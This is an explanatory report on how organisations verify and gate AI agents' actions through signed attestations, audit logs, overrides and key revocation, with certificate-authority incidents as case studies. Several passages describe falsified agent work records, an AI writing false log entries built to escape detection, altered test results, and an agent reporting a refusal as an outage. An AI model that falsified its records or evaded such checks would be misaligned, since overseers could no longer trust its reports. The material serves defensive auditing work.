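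The test version also had smaller gaps. It recognised a tool by the names of its module and function, so an attacker could presumably have rewritten the code, kept the names and passed the check. It checked only the first agent to receive a request, not the agents that received it later. It also stored a certificate's expiry date outside the signed data, so someone able to edit the certificate could extend the approval indefinitely.

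A matching configuration doesn't protect the agent from prompt injection, either. The system stopped about half of these attacks with or without the comparison.

In this system, too, the agent's own organisation gives the approval. A receiving hospital learns that the agent is running what its owner approved, but not whether anyone independent has assessed it. The same format could include a signature from an outside approver, and the hospital's gate could require one.

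### When an update voids the approval

Suppose that on 12 January 2027 the vendor replaces model 4.1 with model 4.2. The next morning a patient asks for a renewal. The laboratory, the pharmacy network and the interaction service all sign that the patient's conditions hold. But the report from the agent's computer lists model 4.2, and the medical director approved 4.1. The gate therefore blocks the renewal, even though the patient's evidence is valid and the approval of 4.1 has eleven weeks left.

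The vendor might object, perhaps correctly, that 4.2 is the better model. In this invented case, the assessor runs both versions on 500 past requests. Version 4.1 wrongly recommends 10 renewals and version 4.2 only 6. But 5 of version 4.2's errors involve blood thinners, compared with 1 of version 4.1's. The medical director therefore approves 4.2 for everything on the list except blood thinners, which go to a physician. If the old approval had carried over automatically, it would have let 4.2 make more mistakes with some of the most dangerous drugs on the list.

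Until the new approval arrives, the clinic can keep using 4.1 if the vendor still offers it, or have its physicians handle the renewals. Keeping 4.1 is usually more convenient, unless the update fixed a serious security flaw.

If the vendor issues an update every month and each assessment takes six weeks, the clinic can assess at most eight or nine of the twelve updates in a year. Exact matching also treats trivial changes like major ones, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes their hash. The clinic could decide in advance that small changes to the instructions need only a rerun of the 500 cases, while a new model needs a full assessment. Someone other than the vendor should decide which changes count as small, since the vendor saves money each time it avoids a full assessment.

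Unannounced updates are harder to handle. Many agents call a model that runs on another company's servers, so the clinic's computer has the model's name but can't measure its files. If that company changes the model and keeps the name, the report still matches the approval and the gate lets the renewal through. The clinic can ask for a fixed version in its contract, but it would have to trust the company to supply it. It could also send the model a set of test questions every day and look for changes in the answers, a simple form of the monitoring that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, where auditors use statistical signatures to check that the deployed model is the one they examined. Such tests can reveal a large change, but a small one could look like ordinary variation in the answers.

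## How is a false attestation discovered?

A false attestation can pass every check the gate makes, and an auditor who repeats those checks a year later will get the same results. To discover the falsehood, someone needs information that didn't come from the attester.

A second party can check the fact again (a back-check), or the gate's operator can send the attester requests with known answers (seeded cases). An investigator can compare the attestation with records that other parties wrote, or with what happened afterwards. Attesters can also publish their statements so people who know the truth can object. How well each method works depends on whether the attester made a mistake, lied, or lost control of its key or its data.

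| Method | Error | Dishonesty | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-checks | Expose it unless both checkers use the same faulty source | Expose it if the lie falls in the sample | Expose it unless the intruder altered a source that both checkers use |
| Seeded cases | Expose it if the seeds resemble the requests that go wrong | Expose an attester that signs without checking, but not one that lies only for a chosen client | Miss a thief who signs with a stolen key |
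| Independent records | Expose it if they cover the same event | The same, unless the two writers collude | Expose a stolen key if the attester's own list lacks the statement |
| Later outcomes | Expose it if the falsehood causes visible harm | The same | The same |
| Public logs | Expose it if someone who knows the truth looks | The same | The same, provided that the gate rejects unlogged statements |

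### How many back-checks does a discovery take?

Suppose that 1 per cent of a service's attestations are false, that a second party re-checks a random 5 per cent of them, and that the re-check is always right. The chance that any one attestation is both false and re-checked is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

The chance of no discovery after n attestations is 0.9995^n, which falls to 5 per cent when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995 ≈ 5,990.

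So the service issues about 5,990 attestations before the chance of discovering at least one false one reaches 95 per cent. If the second party re-checks every attestation, the chance that a given attestation leads to no discovery falls from 0.9995 to 0.99, and the number needed falls to 299.

Both routes take about 300 re-checks, since 5 per cent of 5,990 is about 300. The lower rate saves no work per discovery, and it allows more harm before then because, on average, about 60 of the 5,990 attestations are false, compared with 3 of the 299.

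Real back-checkers also make mistakes. One that misses half of the false attestations needs about 12,000 attestations instead of 5,990. If a back-checker wrongly contradicts 1 per cent of the true attestations, about half of all disagreements will be its own errors. A disagreement should therefore lead to a third check before anyone penalises the attester. The back-checker also has to check the fact as it stood when the attester signed.

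A back-check only helps if it checks the fact directly, as the colleges in Gujarat did by taking their own pollution readings at the plants. A back-checker that instead looks up a doctor in the same outdated copy of the register will repeat the attester's mistake.

### Rare lies and high stakes

Random sampling works best against frequent errors, but a bribed attester may need to lie only once. If a service signs 100,000 true attestations and one false one, for a doctor who has lost the right to prescribe opioids, a 5 per cent sample has a 5 per cent chance of including the false one. With three false attestations, the chance of catching at least one is 14 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would mean re-checking 63 per cent of all attestations.

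It is more efficient to concentrate the checks where a lie would be most valuable or most harmful. If 1,000 of the 100,000 attestations concern opioids and the clinic can do 5,000 re-checks, it could re-check all 1,000 opioid cases and use the other 4,000 checks on the remaining 99,000. The chance of catching any given false opioid attestation would rise from 5 to 100 per cent, while the rate for everything else would fall only from 5 to about 4 per cent.

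This works when the clinic can tell beforehand which attestations matter most. The clinic should still check some of every kind, because an attester that learned nobody checked acne creams could lie about them without being caught. A uniform sample is also the simplest way to estimate an honest attester's overall error rate, and it can reveal problems where nobody thought to look. Either way, the clinic should choose the sample after the attester has signed, so the attester can't be careful only with the cases that will be checked.

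### Seeded cases

A clinic could test its drug-interaction service by asking about an invented patient who takes two drugs that are dangerous together. A service that confirms every request would fail the first test. If the service skips the check a tenth of the time and confirms anyway, the clinic would need 29 such requests for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The gate has to prevent anyone from filling these prescriptions.

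Seeding doesn't require a second measurement, because the clinic already knows the answer. But it won't catch an attester that lies only for one paying client, since that attester will answer the seeded cases correctly, or a thief with a stolen key, who never receives them. Seeds also have to look like real requests, because an attester that recognises them can check those few carefully and neglect the rest.

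Dai and colleagues used this method to measure how well reviewers detect a falsified record of an agent's work. They took 115 records, changed one thing in a copy of each, and gave the originals and copies to three AI models in separate sessions. Twenty volunteers also reviewed them, with each record decided by a majority vote of three volunteers.

| Reviewer | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
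|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Claude would have wrongly vouched for about half of the altered records. Gemini caught far more, but largely because it rejected records readily, including two in five of the clean ones. A seeded test of an attester therefore needs true cases as well as false ones. With only altered records, Gemini would have looked like by far the best reviewer.

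Dai and colleagues also checked that their changes weren't obvious before using them. They showed another AI model each original beside its altered copy and asked which was which, and they had to revise their method five times before the model did no better than chance. An organisation that uses a few crude, quickly written test cases will probably get results that look better than they should.

### One email claim and three records

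Comparing a statement with other records helps only if somebody else wrote those records. In Zhao's proof, the agent's own log couldn't reveal an omitted email, but a mail gateway's log could. The gateway's log doesn't show whether anyone had permitted the email, so an auditor also needs a complete log of permissions.

Zhao gives the example of a fictional firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The claim is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or the records that would settle it. Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For the narrower claim to be true, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment before each email was sent. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, each keep a separate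 log.

| Email | What the logs contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The permission server recorded an approval for this recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered a matching email four seconds later | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent logged a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete permission log has no approval | Broke the policy |
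| tx-31 | The agent's entry names no permission, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log doesn't mention it and the server has no matching permission | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

Email tx-23 alone shows that the claim about March is false, whatever happened with the other three. To prove the claim true, the auditor would have to match every relevant delivery in the gateway's log to a permission and know that no email could bypass the gateway. If a compliance service had signed the firm's claim, one noncompliant email could expose the service, but compliant emails would clear it only if the records covered the whole month.

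These verdicts still depend on the outside logs being accurate. Zhao invented the records as a teaching example and hasn't tested the method. He suggests testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, which may be "undecidable".

### Testing a second record

The closest experiment is again by Dai and colleagues. They used a logger outside the software that ran the agent to record every message to and from the AI model, every program that started and every file that changed. They compared this log with the agent software's own record. Anything found only in the outside log was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record had been invented or altered.

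The comparison exposed all 28 deliberately falsified runs, even though every hash chain had verified. A stricter test, with rules fixed before the records existed, detected 64 of 66 alterations, and its search for invented or altered entries raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules set beforehand also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Adding exceptions after seeing the records cut that to one.

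They also gave an AI model the rules and had it write 100 false entries designed to escape detection. The original check missed 35, all of which reused a genuine sentence from the same record. After the first 50 attempts, they made a one-line repair to the check, which then caught all of the next 50.

Detection was harder when software changed a failing test result to a pass before the AI model saw it, because the false result also entered the outside log of messages. The log of programs still contained the test program's failing exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test failed. The independent record therefore has to start as close to the event as possible, before anyone can alter what reaches it.

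These tests covered five kinds of agent software and tasks of at most seven minutes, and they relied on the keeper of the outside log being honest. Dai and colleagues compared the log with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

The same comparison could reveal a stolen key. A gate could send the licensing board a daily list of the attestations it had accepted under the board's signature, and the board could check the list against its own record for any that it never issued. An intruder who could also edit that record would avoid detection, so the board should keep it on a separate system.

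### Waiting to see what happens

Sometimes the consequences reveal that an attestation was false. A release that supposedly passed its tests crashes, or a patient reacts badly to a combination of drugs that the interaction service had cleared. But many false attestations do no visible harm. If a dangerous combination injures 1 patient in 50, the service would have to clear it wrongly 149 times before there was a 95 per cent chance of at least one injury, and the patient's doctor might attribute that injury to the illness rather than the drugs.

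An investigator can also learn little about formal facts from outcomes. A doctor with a suspended licence can prescribe the right drug, and the patient can recover even though the licensing check was wrong. Wrongful refusals are even harder to detect this way, because the gate blocks the action and nobody sees what it would have led to.

Outcomes are more useful for judging an attester over many cases. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) considers networks in which AI agents hire other agents, and attesters test the agents and vouch for their abilities. Mittal proposes that customers compare each attester's predictions with their own results, and give less weight to attesters whose predictions are regularly too optimistic.

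Suppose an attester signs that an agent gets 95 per cent of contract summaries right, and a customer finds 15 mistakes in 100 summaries. If the 95 per cent were accurate and the mistakes independent, 15 or more mistakes would occur in about one in 7,000 such samples. A customer who finds 3 mistakes in 20 summaries sees the same error rate, but 3 or more mistakes would occur by chance in about one in 13 samples of that size. Small customers may therefore have to pool their results to tell a false attestation from bad luck. They also have to allow for differences in the work, since an agent that does well on standard contracts may struggle with unusual ones through no fault of the attester.

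### Certificate Transparency

Websites already rely on a public system for exposing false attestations. A web certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a domain name. Hundreds of these authorities exist, and a browser that trusts one will normally accept its certificate for any site. Before public logs, a domain's owner might never have seen a false certificate for it. Certificate Transparency, which engineers developed after the DigiNotar breach of 2011, makes certificates public in four steps.

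1. *Submission.* The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, and sends a preliminary version of the certificate to public logs. Browsers won't accept this version.
2. *Signed timestamp.* Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The authority normally puts these promises into the final certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
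3. *Inclusion.* The log adds the certificate to a tree of hashes and signs the hash at the top, which summarises everything in the log.
4. *Monitoring.* Services called monitors read the new entries and alert the owners of the domains. An owner who never asked for a certificate can report it.

The tree lets anyone check whether a certificate is in the log without downloading the log. Take a log with four certificates, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. The top hash is

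H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)),

where H again stands for hashing and ‖ for joining. To prove that the third certificate is there, the log supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The checker computes c from the certificate, combines it with the two supplied values, and compares the result with the signed top hash. For a million certificates, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, so the operator can't quietly delete an entry from a log that others have already seen.

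In the first step, the authority itself checks that the applicant controls the domain, and no later step repeats this check. A false certificate therefore gets a valid timestamp and proof of inclusion like any other. The system shows the certificate to people who may know the truth, but the domain's owner has to recognise it as false.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes two ways the log's operator can also cheat. The operator can sign a timestamp for a certificate and never add the certificate to the log, or it can show monitors a different version of the log from the one it shows other people. Treitz found no browser that itself checks whether a certificate is in the log, partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting.

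Treitz used automated proofs to show that the basic system can identify the responsible authority if the logs and monitors are honest, but not if a log hides the false certificate. As an optional remedy, Chrome lets users send Google a sample of the certificates and timestamps they encounter, and Google looks for them in the logs. Treitz proved that this removes the need to trust the logs, at least for the certificates that users report. The domain's owner still benefits only if the monitor acts on the false certificates it finds.

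### Eighteen months in plain sight

From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service that looks up the numerical addresses behind domain names. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports Fina's explanation that it was testing its own systems and entered addresses incorrectly. Fina sent the certificates to public logs, where anyone could have found them.

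Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare then received two private reports and misjudged both, and its staff began to respond only after a message to a public mailing list on 3 September. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a public post from that day, noted that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina had already revoked the other nine, five of them within 33 minutes of issue.

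Cloudflare runs public logs and sells a service that watches them for other companies. But its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. It also received too many alerts for staff to review by hand, so it hadn't switched them on for all its domains. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's software didn't.

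Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one". Browsers generally require proof that a certificate was logged, but most programs that look up domain names do not. If Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, programs that trusted Fina could still have accepted them, and the monitors would not have found them.

Other certificate authorities have found mistakes late or by chance. SECOM's *Invalid stateOrProvinceName* describes how a meeting with a customer brought to light 167 certificates with an invalid location field, issued between October and December 2025. TunTrust's *SSL OV mis-issuance against CP/CPS (Email attribute)* describes a single faulty certificate that the authority identified about ten weeks after issuing it. These were errors of form, much less serious than issuing a certificate for someone else's address.

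After the certificate authority SSL.com learned that one of its methods for checking domains was faulty, it searched every certificate it had issued with that method. SecurityWeek reports that it found ten more bad certificates, with the problem going back to June 2024. Any attester that has recorded how it checked each fact could do the same, so one discovery can expose many other false attestations.

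An attestation log for agents would need a gate that refuses unlogged statements, a named person who reads the alerts, and protection for patients' privacy. A doctor could get a private alert whenever the licensing board attests to their registration, and would notice a prescription request that they knew nothing about. A wrong answer from a drug-interaction check is harder to catch this way, because the patient and the doctor may not know that it is wrong.

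### Bonds and repeatable tests

Mittal's other proposals try to make false attestations easier to prove and more expensive. He starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and will pay only an average price. Sellers of good products then earn too little and leave the market. Mittal expects the same to happen to reliable AI agents if unreliable ones can make the same claims for free.

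One proposal is for attesters to publish enough for others to repeat their work. The attester would sign a record of which public test it ran, the random seed it used and the full transcript, rather than a statement that the agent is good. The attestation would go into an append-only log, and anyone could rerun the test. The attester would also post a bond, which would go to a harmed customer if a rerun showed that the attester had inflated the result.

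The bond has to be much larger than the gain from a lie, because most lies go undetected. If a false attestation earns $1,000 and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone re-runs it, a bond of $21,000 makes the expected loss $1,050, which is just enough to deter a single lie. But if the attester tells ten lies against the same bond, it gains $10,000 and has about a 40 per cent chance of being caught at least once, so its expected loss is only about $8,400. Lying is then profitable unless the attester has to post a new bond for each attestation or repay what it earned. Re-running every high-stakes attestation would help more, since even a small bond deters an attester that is certain to lose it.

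A bond also punishes honest mistakes, and it doesn't deter a thief who uses a stolen key, because the thief has no money at risk. So before anyone pays out, it matters who made the false statement and why.

Mittal also expects future income to restrain cheats. If an agent gains g each period from an exaggerated claim, has a chance p of exposure each period, and values income one period later at δ times its present worth, he estimates the loss from exposure at about

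δ / (1 − δ) × p × g.

With a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, this exceeds the monthly gain only if δ is above about 0.95. The same reasoning should apply to attesters, so an attester that plans to stay in business for years would probably meet that condition, but one that expects to close soon would not.

None of this has had a live trial. Mittal ran a simulation in which good agents were right 92 per cent of the time and poor ones 55 per cent. The share of agents that exaggerated fell from a majority to almost none once exaggerating cost more than it earned. The simulated agents followed the rules of his theory, and none used a language model. The result therefore shows that the argument is consistent but is weak evidence of how a real market would behave. Mittal acknowledges this, and also that an attester and an agent's owner could collude and profit until customers had seen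 enough bad results.

### Facts that nobody can check twice

Repeating a check requires the fact, or good evidence of it, to still be there.

| Attested fact | Can someone check it again later? |
|---|---|
| This version of the software passed these tests | Yes, if somebody keeps the software, the tests and the same set-up |
| The doctor's registration was valid at 9:00 | Yes, if the board keeps a dated history |
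| An agent scored 91 per cent on a public test | Roughly, because a model's answers can vary and its owner may have replaced it |
| An agent scored 91 per cent on a secret test | Only someone with access to the test can |
| The patient's blood pressure was normal this morning | No, a new reading describes a different moment |
| The patient said that they took no other drugs | Only if there is a recording, and even that doesn't show whether it was true |
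| A physician judged the drug suitable | No, a second physician can only give another opinion |

An organisation can move some facts up this table by keeping more evidence. A laboratory can store part of a blood sample, and a clinic can keep timestamped readings from a blood-pressure monitor. Where that isn't possible, two people can check the fact at the same time, before the agent acts.

Customers can't repeat a test if the attester keeps the questions secret, but publishing them would let a developer train an agent to answer them. The attester could let a second auditor see the questions under a confidentiality agreement, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

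Repeating a test exactly can still confirm a misleading result. An attester might try an agent on ten public tests and publish only the one with the best score. Anyone who re-runs that test will get the same high score, and Mittal concedes that a public log wouldn't reveal the bias either. To prevent this, someone other than the attester has to choose the test before seeing any results.

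## What should happen when an attester is unavailable, wrong or compromised?

When an attester goes offline, the statements it has already signed remain valid, so the gate only needs a way to handle requests until the service returns. An honest mistake casts doubt on particular statements and on the actions that relied on them. A stolen signing key casts doubt on every statement signed with it since the theft, including the true ones. These failures need different responses, because revoking a key over an outage would discard good evidence, while waiting out a theft would let the thief keep signing.

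### When an attester doesn't answer

Suppose an action needs three attesters, each of which is up 99.9 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are up together 0.999³ ≈ 99.7 per cent of the time, so the gate blocks the action for about 26 hours a year, compared with 9 hours for a single attester. If a clinic's agent makes 100,000 requests spread evenly over the year, the gate will block about 300 of them. If the three attesters always went down together, for example because they ran on the same cloud service, the gate would block the action for only about 9 hours a year. Shared dependencies can therefore make a gate that needs all of its attesters slightly more available, although they also make the attesters worse at exposing false statements.

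When an attester is unavailable, the simplest response is to refuse the action. Salfeld-Nebgen's gate does this by default, and his paper makes no separate provision for outages. Refusal suits most actions because they can wait. For example, the release of a new software feature can usually be delayed for a few days. Refusal also prevents an attacker from bypassing the check by knocking the attester offline.

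Waiting and trying again works for outages of a few minutes. In the courier design, however, the other attestations can expire during the wait. If they last five minutes and the unavailable attester returns after twenty, the agent has to collect the whole set again. Thousands of held requests may also reach the attester as soon as it recovers and bring it down again, so agents should spread out their retries and send urgent requests first.

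A substitute attester can remove most of the delay. If each of the three attesters has a substitute that is also up 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently, the blocked time falls from 26 hours a year to about a minute and a half. The organisation has to register the substitute's key beforehand, because a gate that accepts unfamiliar keys during an outage will also accept an attacker's. The substitute should be as strict as the original, or an attacker could take the original offline to get a more lenient check. For some facts, such as the status of a licence, the only substitute is a copy that may be out of date.

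The gate also has to confirm that the attester is unavailable. In the courier design, a refusal and an outage can look the same to the gate, because the attestation is missing in both cases. An agent that got a refusal from the registration service could report that the service was down. The gate should therefore contact the attester directly before it turns to a substitute or allows an override.

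### When refusing is dangerous

Refusing an action can also cause harm. A patient with epilepsy who runs out of medicine may have a seizure within days. If a code-review service is down, a company may be unable to release a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using.

The gate's operator can compare the harm from delay with the harm from acting on a false assumption. In an invented case, 1 in 10,000 renewal requests comes from a prescriber whose registration has lapsed, and 1 in 50 patients who miss a weekend of their epilepsy drug has a seizure. Even if every renewal under a lapsed registration caused serious harm, refusing all renewals for the weekend would harm 200 times as many patients. The result could differ if someone had caused the outage on purpose, because a much larger share of requests during it would then be improper.

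For such cases the organisation needs an emergency override, which hospitals often call "breaking the glass". A safe one has three features.

- *A named person.* Someone from a list drawn up in advance, such as the physician on call, authorises the action with a login that the agent can't use. The agent may ask for an override but can't grant one.
- *A narrow scope.* The override replaces one missing attestation for one request, and every other condition still applies. For the epilepsy drug, it might cover three days' supply instead of ninety. It can't replace an attester's "no".
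- *A later review.* When the attester returns, the gate asks whether the fact held at the time of the action. Someone other than the physician on call reads the case by the next working day.

An override can let a clinic act without fresh confirmation of a registration, but it doesn't change the underlying fact or the law. A prescription under a lapsed registration is still unlawful.

The number of overrides is worth watching. If 30 of the 300 blocked requests are urgent, one reviewer can easily read all 30 overrides. But 3,000 overrides in the log would probably mean that staff are using them to avoid the check, much as people click through permission prompts.

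### Tracing the effects of a wrong statement

An attester that discovers a mistake should sign a correction that identifies the original statement and gives the right value. It should keep the original, which is the evidence of why the gate acted. The original signature still verifies after the correction, so the gate has to check for corrections until the attestation expires.

Finding the actions that relied on the mistake is harder. Suppose a drug-interaction service discovers on 10 March that its database has lacked a warning against combining two heart drugs since 3 March. During that week it cleared 2,000 prescriptions for one clinic, 14 of which combined the two drugs. The clinic can find all 2,000 only if its log links each action to the attestations it relied on. Salfeld-Nebgen's log does this by keeping the signed attestations with each decision.

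But the attestations in his prescribing example don't identify the drugs, so the clinic would have to search its patient records to separate the 14 dangerous prescriptions from the other 1,986. If each attestation also named the drugs and the version of the database, the clinic could find the 14 in seconds by searching the log.

The organisation can find out which decisions would have changed by replacing the false value with the true one and running the policy again. If a test service reported 94 per cent coverage for a release and the real figure was 85, the release would still have met the 80 per cent requirement, but if the real figure was 70, the gate would have refused it. Rerunning the policy requires the log to record which version applied as well. The search should include refusals, because a false denial may have left a patient without a drug.

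Execution receipts can carry one error into later actions. Suppose an attester confuses two patients when one of them transfers to the clinic, and the gate releases the wrong person's records. The receipt for the release is genuine, because the release did happen. The next day an agent uses that receipt to obtain a prescription, and the prescription's receipt later supports a renewal.

A search for the false attestation finds only the release of the records, because the prescription and the renewal had their own attestations. The clinic therefore has to trace each receipt to the actions that used it, then trace the receipts from those actions, until it finds no more. If every receipt supports three later actions, one false attestation affects 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 actions after three steps. Some may have happened at another hospital, which has to search its own log.

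Once the organisation has its list, it has to decide what to do about each action.

| Affected action | Likely response | Reason for care |
|---|---|---|
| A prescription that the patient hasn't collected | Cancel it and tell the prescriber | The patient may need another drug at once |
| A drug that the patient has taken for a week | Call the patient and have a physician decide | Stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous |
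| A faulty software release | Return to the previous version | The release may have fixed a security hole |
| A payment to the wrong account | Ask the bank to recall it | The recipient may have moved the money |
| Medical records sent to the wrong clinic | Ask the clinic to delete them and tell the patient | Nobody can undo what staff there have read |

Speed matters most for actions still in progress, so the uncollected prescriptions come first. A reversal can be as consequential as the original action, so an agent shouldn't carry out reversals in bulk without going through the gate. Cancelling all 2,000 prescriptions because 14 were dangerous could easily do more harm than the original error. The organisation should tell anyone at risk even when it can't reverse or repair anything. The attester has to warn its other clients, because only it knows who they are.

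### Dating a stolen key

The remedy for a stolen key is revocation, which means telling every gate to stop accepting the key's signatures. This deals with future requests but doesn't establish which earlier signatures were genuine. A signature doesn't show when it was made, and a thief can write any date into a statement before signing it.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes dating signed records by the time an outside log recorded them. In its protocol, called Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for the request and its result. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then sends it to a public transparency log. Neither the agent nor its operator holds the service's key.

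When a service's key is revoked in Sello, a public list gives the time of revocation. The owner rejects any receipt that the log recorded at or after that time and accepts earlier ones. The log's time is used because a thief with the key can backdate the time written inside a receipt. Sello's receipts are evidence that an action took place, not that its preconditions held. A gate could date attestations in the same way if it refused any that weren't in the log.

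Suppose a thief copies an attester's key at the start of day 1. The attester notices at the start of day 9 and revokes the key at the start of day 10. Between the theft and the revocation, the attester signs 200 genuine statements a day, and the thief signs 6 false ones in total.

| When the log recorded the statement | What it could be | Result under Figuera's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Genuine | Accepted |
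| Days 1 to 8, before anyone noticed | Genuine or forged | Accepted |
| Day 9, after the discovery | Genuine or forged | Accepted |
| Day 10 or later | Forged, or genuine but logged late | Rejected |
| Never | Genuine or forged, with no reliable date | Rejected |

The 1,806 statements from days 1 to 9 remain in doubt. The rule accepts them all, including the 6 forgeries. Figuera acknowledges that forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation will pass. The attester could move the revocation time back to day 1, but that would also reject 1,800 genuine statements. To tell the forgeries from the genuine statements, it needs its own record of what it signed, kept where the thief couldn't alter it.

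If the attester had suspended the key on day 9, as soon as it suspected a theft, about 200 fewer genuine statements would have come into doubt and the thief would have had one less day to use the key. The attester can easily lift a suspension if the suspicion proves wrong. The start of the doubtful period is harder to determine, because an investigator often can't tell when a thief copied a key. If the attester last confirmed that its systems were clean 30 days before it noticed the theft, it may have to treat every statement from those 30 days as doubtful.

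Sello also allows owners to keep a copy of the list of revoked keys for up to 24 hours, so some may accept forgeries for a day after the revocation. A gate for dangerous drugs should check the current list before each action. Services may send receipts to the log in the background, so a genuine receipt from late on day 9 could reach the log on day 10 and fail. The service would then have to sign it again with a new key.

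An owner who wants to review every doubtful receipt also needs to find them all, and a log can leave some out even if it proves that each receipt it returns is authentic. Figuera suggests getting a signed statement from the log that its answer is complete, downloading the whole log, or using several independent logs. The cryptography takes only about 0.45 milliseconds per receipt on a laptop, excluding the time needed to reach a public log. Getting services to take part is harder, and according to Figuera, none had done so when the draft appeared in May 2026.

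### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that vouched for websites worldwide, issued legally binding electronic signatures and supplied certificates to the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs the 2011 break-in. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network with the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

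DigiNotar's daily test comparing its certificates with its office records had stopped working. When the test was running again on 19 July, it exposed false certificates. Staff revoked those they found, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the intrusion. They didn't tell their customers or the government.

They had missed a false certificate for Google's sites. An attacker used it for weeks to pose as Google to roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran, and may have obtained their passwords. On 28 August a Gmail user wrote on a Google forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, so it didn't rely on DigiNotar's signature alone. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after discovering the break-in.

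Revoking the known forgeries was no longer enough. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, and most of the logs were on the same machines. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that someone had tampered with the logs, so the absence of a suspicious entry proved nothing. They identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others. Nor was it safe to accept every certificate dated before the break-in, because the intruder might have made copies with the same dates and serial numbers as real ones. A log outside DigiNotar's control, like the one in Figuera's design, could have shown which certificates existed before 17 June.

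On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the service through which browsers checked whether a certificate was still valid, so that it returned "revoked" for any serial number missing from the office records. This covered forgeries that nobody had found yet, but it would have missed any that reused a genuine serial number.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September and took over the company's operations. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then stopped trusting it too. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

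### When an attester is too widely used to drop

The Dutch state couldn't stop using DigiNotar immediately. The trade magazine CIO reported that DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands. Agencies could replace those on public websites within days, but many others secured automatic traffic between computers. The vehicle registry, for example, exchanged data with the police and insurance companies, and all of them had to change certificates at the same time or the connections would fail. The interior minister therefore chose a "phased and controlled" replacement.

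Microsoft was about to release an update that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. At the Dutch government's explicit request, it delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week, according to Forstrom's *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise* (2011). Dutch users could still install it by hand. The delay kept public services running but left people who didn't install the update less protected. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* cites a newspaper report that the government told citizens to return to pen and paper in the meantime.

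The replacement took about two months. DigiNotar's government certificates lost their validity on 28 September and most of the others on 1 November. Even then, the tax administration kept some of its DigiNotar certificates, after adding security measures and accepting the remaining risk.

A review by the government's audit service found that the state had been poorly prepared. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012) reports that nobody knew how many of the government's DigiNotar certificates each public body held or which processes depended on them. The agency in charge of the scheme asked its users for an inventory only after the crisis had begun. Public services escaped major lasting disruption, partly through luck. The threat to government certificates became clear on a Friday, so staff had the weekend to work, and many of those involved had recently taken part in a cyber exercise. *DigiNotar*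 (van der Meulen, 2013) lists the lack of an effective mitigation strategy among the weaknesses that turned a problem into a disaster.

An organisation with a gate can prepare more easily, because the skill contracts already list which actions need which attesters. It can switch off one attester for an hour in a test and see which actions stop. It should register substitutes where they exist and decide which actions would come first if people had to check facts by hand. A clinic has no substitute for its state's licensing board, but if a thief stole the board's key, the clinic could reject everything signed with it and confirm the most urgent registrations by telephone until the board had a new key.

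### Gradual distrust

Browser makers can move more slowly when they have no reason to doubt the existing certificates. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large certificate authority, because of Entrust's conduct rather than a break-in (Google, 2024). *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) cites six months of public incident reports that showed "a pattern of concerning behaviors".

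The cut-off was 11 November 2024, four and a half months after the announcement. Chrome continued to accept certificates from before that date until they expired, so websites didn't immediately stop working. Site owners could gain time by getting one more Entrust certificate before the deadline, but they would eventually have to find another supplier.

Chrome applies the cut-off to the date a public log gave the certificate, so Entrust couldn't have avoided it by backdating certificates. Figuera suggests that no current transparency-log system dates revocation by the log's clock. Chrome's rule for Entrust comes close, but it limits trust in a company rather than revoking a stolen key.

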